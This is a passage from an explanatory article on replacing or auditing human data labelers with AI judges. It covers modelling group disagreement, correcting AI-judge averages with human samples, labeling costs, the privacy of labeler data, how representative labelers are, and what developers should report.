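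The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so real data are a harder test. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted how different groups rate politeness better than models trained on majority votes or raw labels. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to a lack of systematic variation between groups, but they had reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, which could have hidden small differences like those Occhipinti and colleagues found in the same source.

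NUTMEG also treats people as unreliable when they disagree with their own group. If the groups are age brackets, a pharmacist who spots a dangerous combination of drugs looks careless, and so does someone who is torn over telling the father. Repeat labels and reasons are still needed to distinguish such people from careless labelers.

### Correcting an average

Human labels can correct an overall figure from AI judges, and for preferences this takes only a subtraction. If AI judges prefer the new model on 80% of 10,000 items, and on a random 500 of them people prefer it 15 percentage points less often than the AI judges do, the corrected figure is 65%. When responses are simply correct or incorrect, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest a way to need fewer human labels. The developer starts with about ten responses that people judged correct and ten they judged incorrect, then collects more of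 whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

Adding AI labels to human labels doesn't always reduce error. Wang and Li used corrected labels to estimate differences between groups of texts, such as how much opinion appears in different news outlets. On two of their three datasets, adding the AI models' top answers with a simple correction gave larger errors than using the human labels alone. Using the models' probabilities instead of their top answers reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21%. When Wang and Li also used the human labels to learn how the probabilities relate to human answers, the error was lower than with human labels alone every time.

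This correction doesn't recover how people's judgments are distributed on each item. A corrected figure of 60% for A is the same whether people split 60–40 on every item or agree on A for 60% of items and on B for the rest. The correction also leaves the AI judge's labels for individual items unchanged, so a reward model trained on them learns the AI judge's verdicts. A developer could apply the same correction to the rate at which two people disagree, but that would also give only an average for the dataset.

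### Cost, privacy and representativeness

Having people label only the most divisive items can cut labeling costs by about half. With 10,000 items and the prices in the budget example, five human labels for every item cost $50,000. If people label only the most divisive fifth, their labels cost $10,000. Ten AI judges can label the rest for $4,000, and five people can audit 2% of those items for $800. A pilot in which 50 people label 200 items and repeat 20 adds $11,000, for a total of $25,800. With 100,000 items and the same pilot, the total is about a third of the all-human cost. An AI judge alone would still be far cheaper, so the extra spending only makes sense if the developer will use the disagreement, and a developer who plans to train on the majority answer can spend less.

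Privacy is a harder problem. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead developers to collect more personal data, but they think better representation outweighs the risk. A developer can reduce the risk by storing only a random code for each person, or by grouping people by their labels instead of by a questionnaire. But a record of someone's answers about religion, illness and politics is sensitive even without a name. Chen and colleagues could tell four labelers apart almost perfectly from 50 labels with explanations, which suggests that a code offers limited protection once explanations are public. Releasing every label, as Xu and colleagues recommend, is therefore safer for questions about formatting than for ones about dying parents. For sensitive questions, a developer could publish the components and give researchers controlled access to the rest.

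The people who label data are also rarely representative, which is a reason to doubt that their disagreement is worth preserving. Quotas help, and so does weighting, up to a point. If a group is 20% of the public but 5% of the sample, each member's label has to count four times, along with any mistakes in it. An AI judge doesn't solve the problem, because it is unrepresentative too, as Occhipinti and colleagues found. With people, the developer can at least find out who is missing and recruit them. If that isn't possible, the developer can honestly make only a narrower claim, such as "these 50 contractors were divided".

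### What to report

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that AI labels should meet the same measurement standards as human coding, and warns that even an AI labeler with 95% accuracy can bias a study if its errors are related to what the study measures. A developer who has replaced human judges should state:

- the AI judge's model, version, prompt and temperature, the number of calls, and how the order of responses varied
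- who the human judges were, how the developer recruited them, and which population they represent
- the number of items, labels and repeats, the delay between repeats, and whether "neither" was an option
- the variance components for people and AI judges on the same items, by type of item, with totals and uncertainty
- where the AI averages depart from the human averages, overall and for each group of people
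- which types of item AI judges now label, what threshold the developer used, and which disagreements the developer treated as error and why
- whether the individual human labels still exist, and what filtering removed
- when people will next check the AI judge, including after every change of model version
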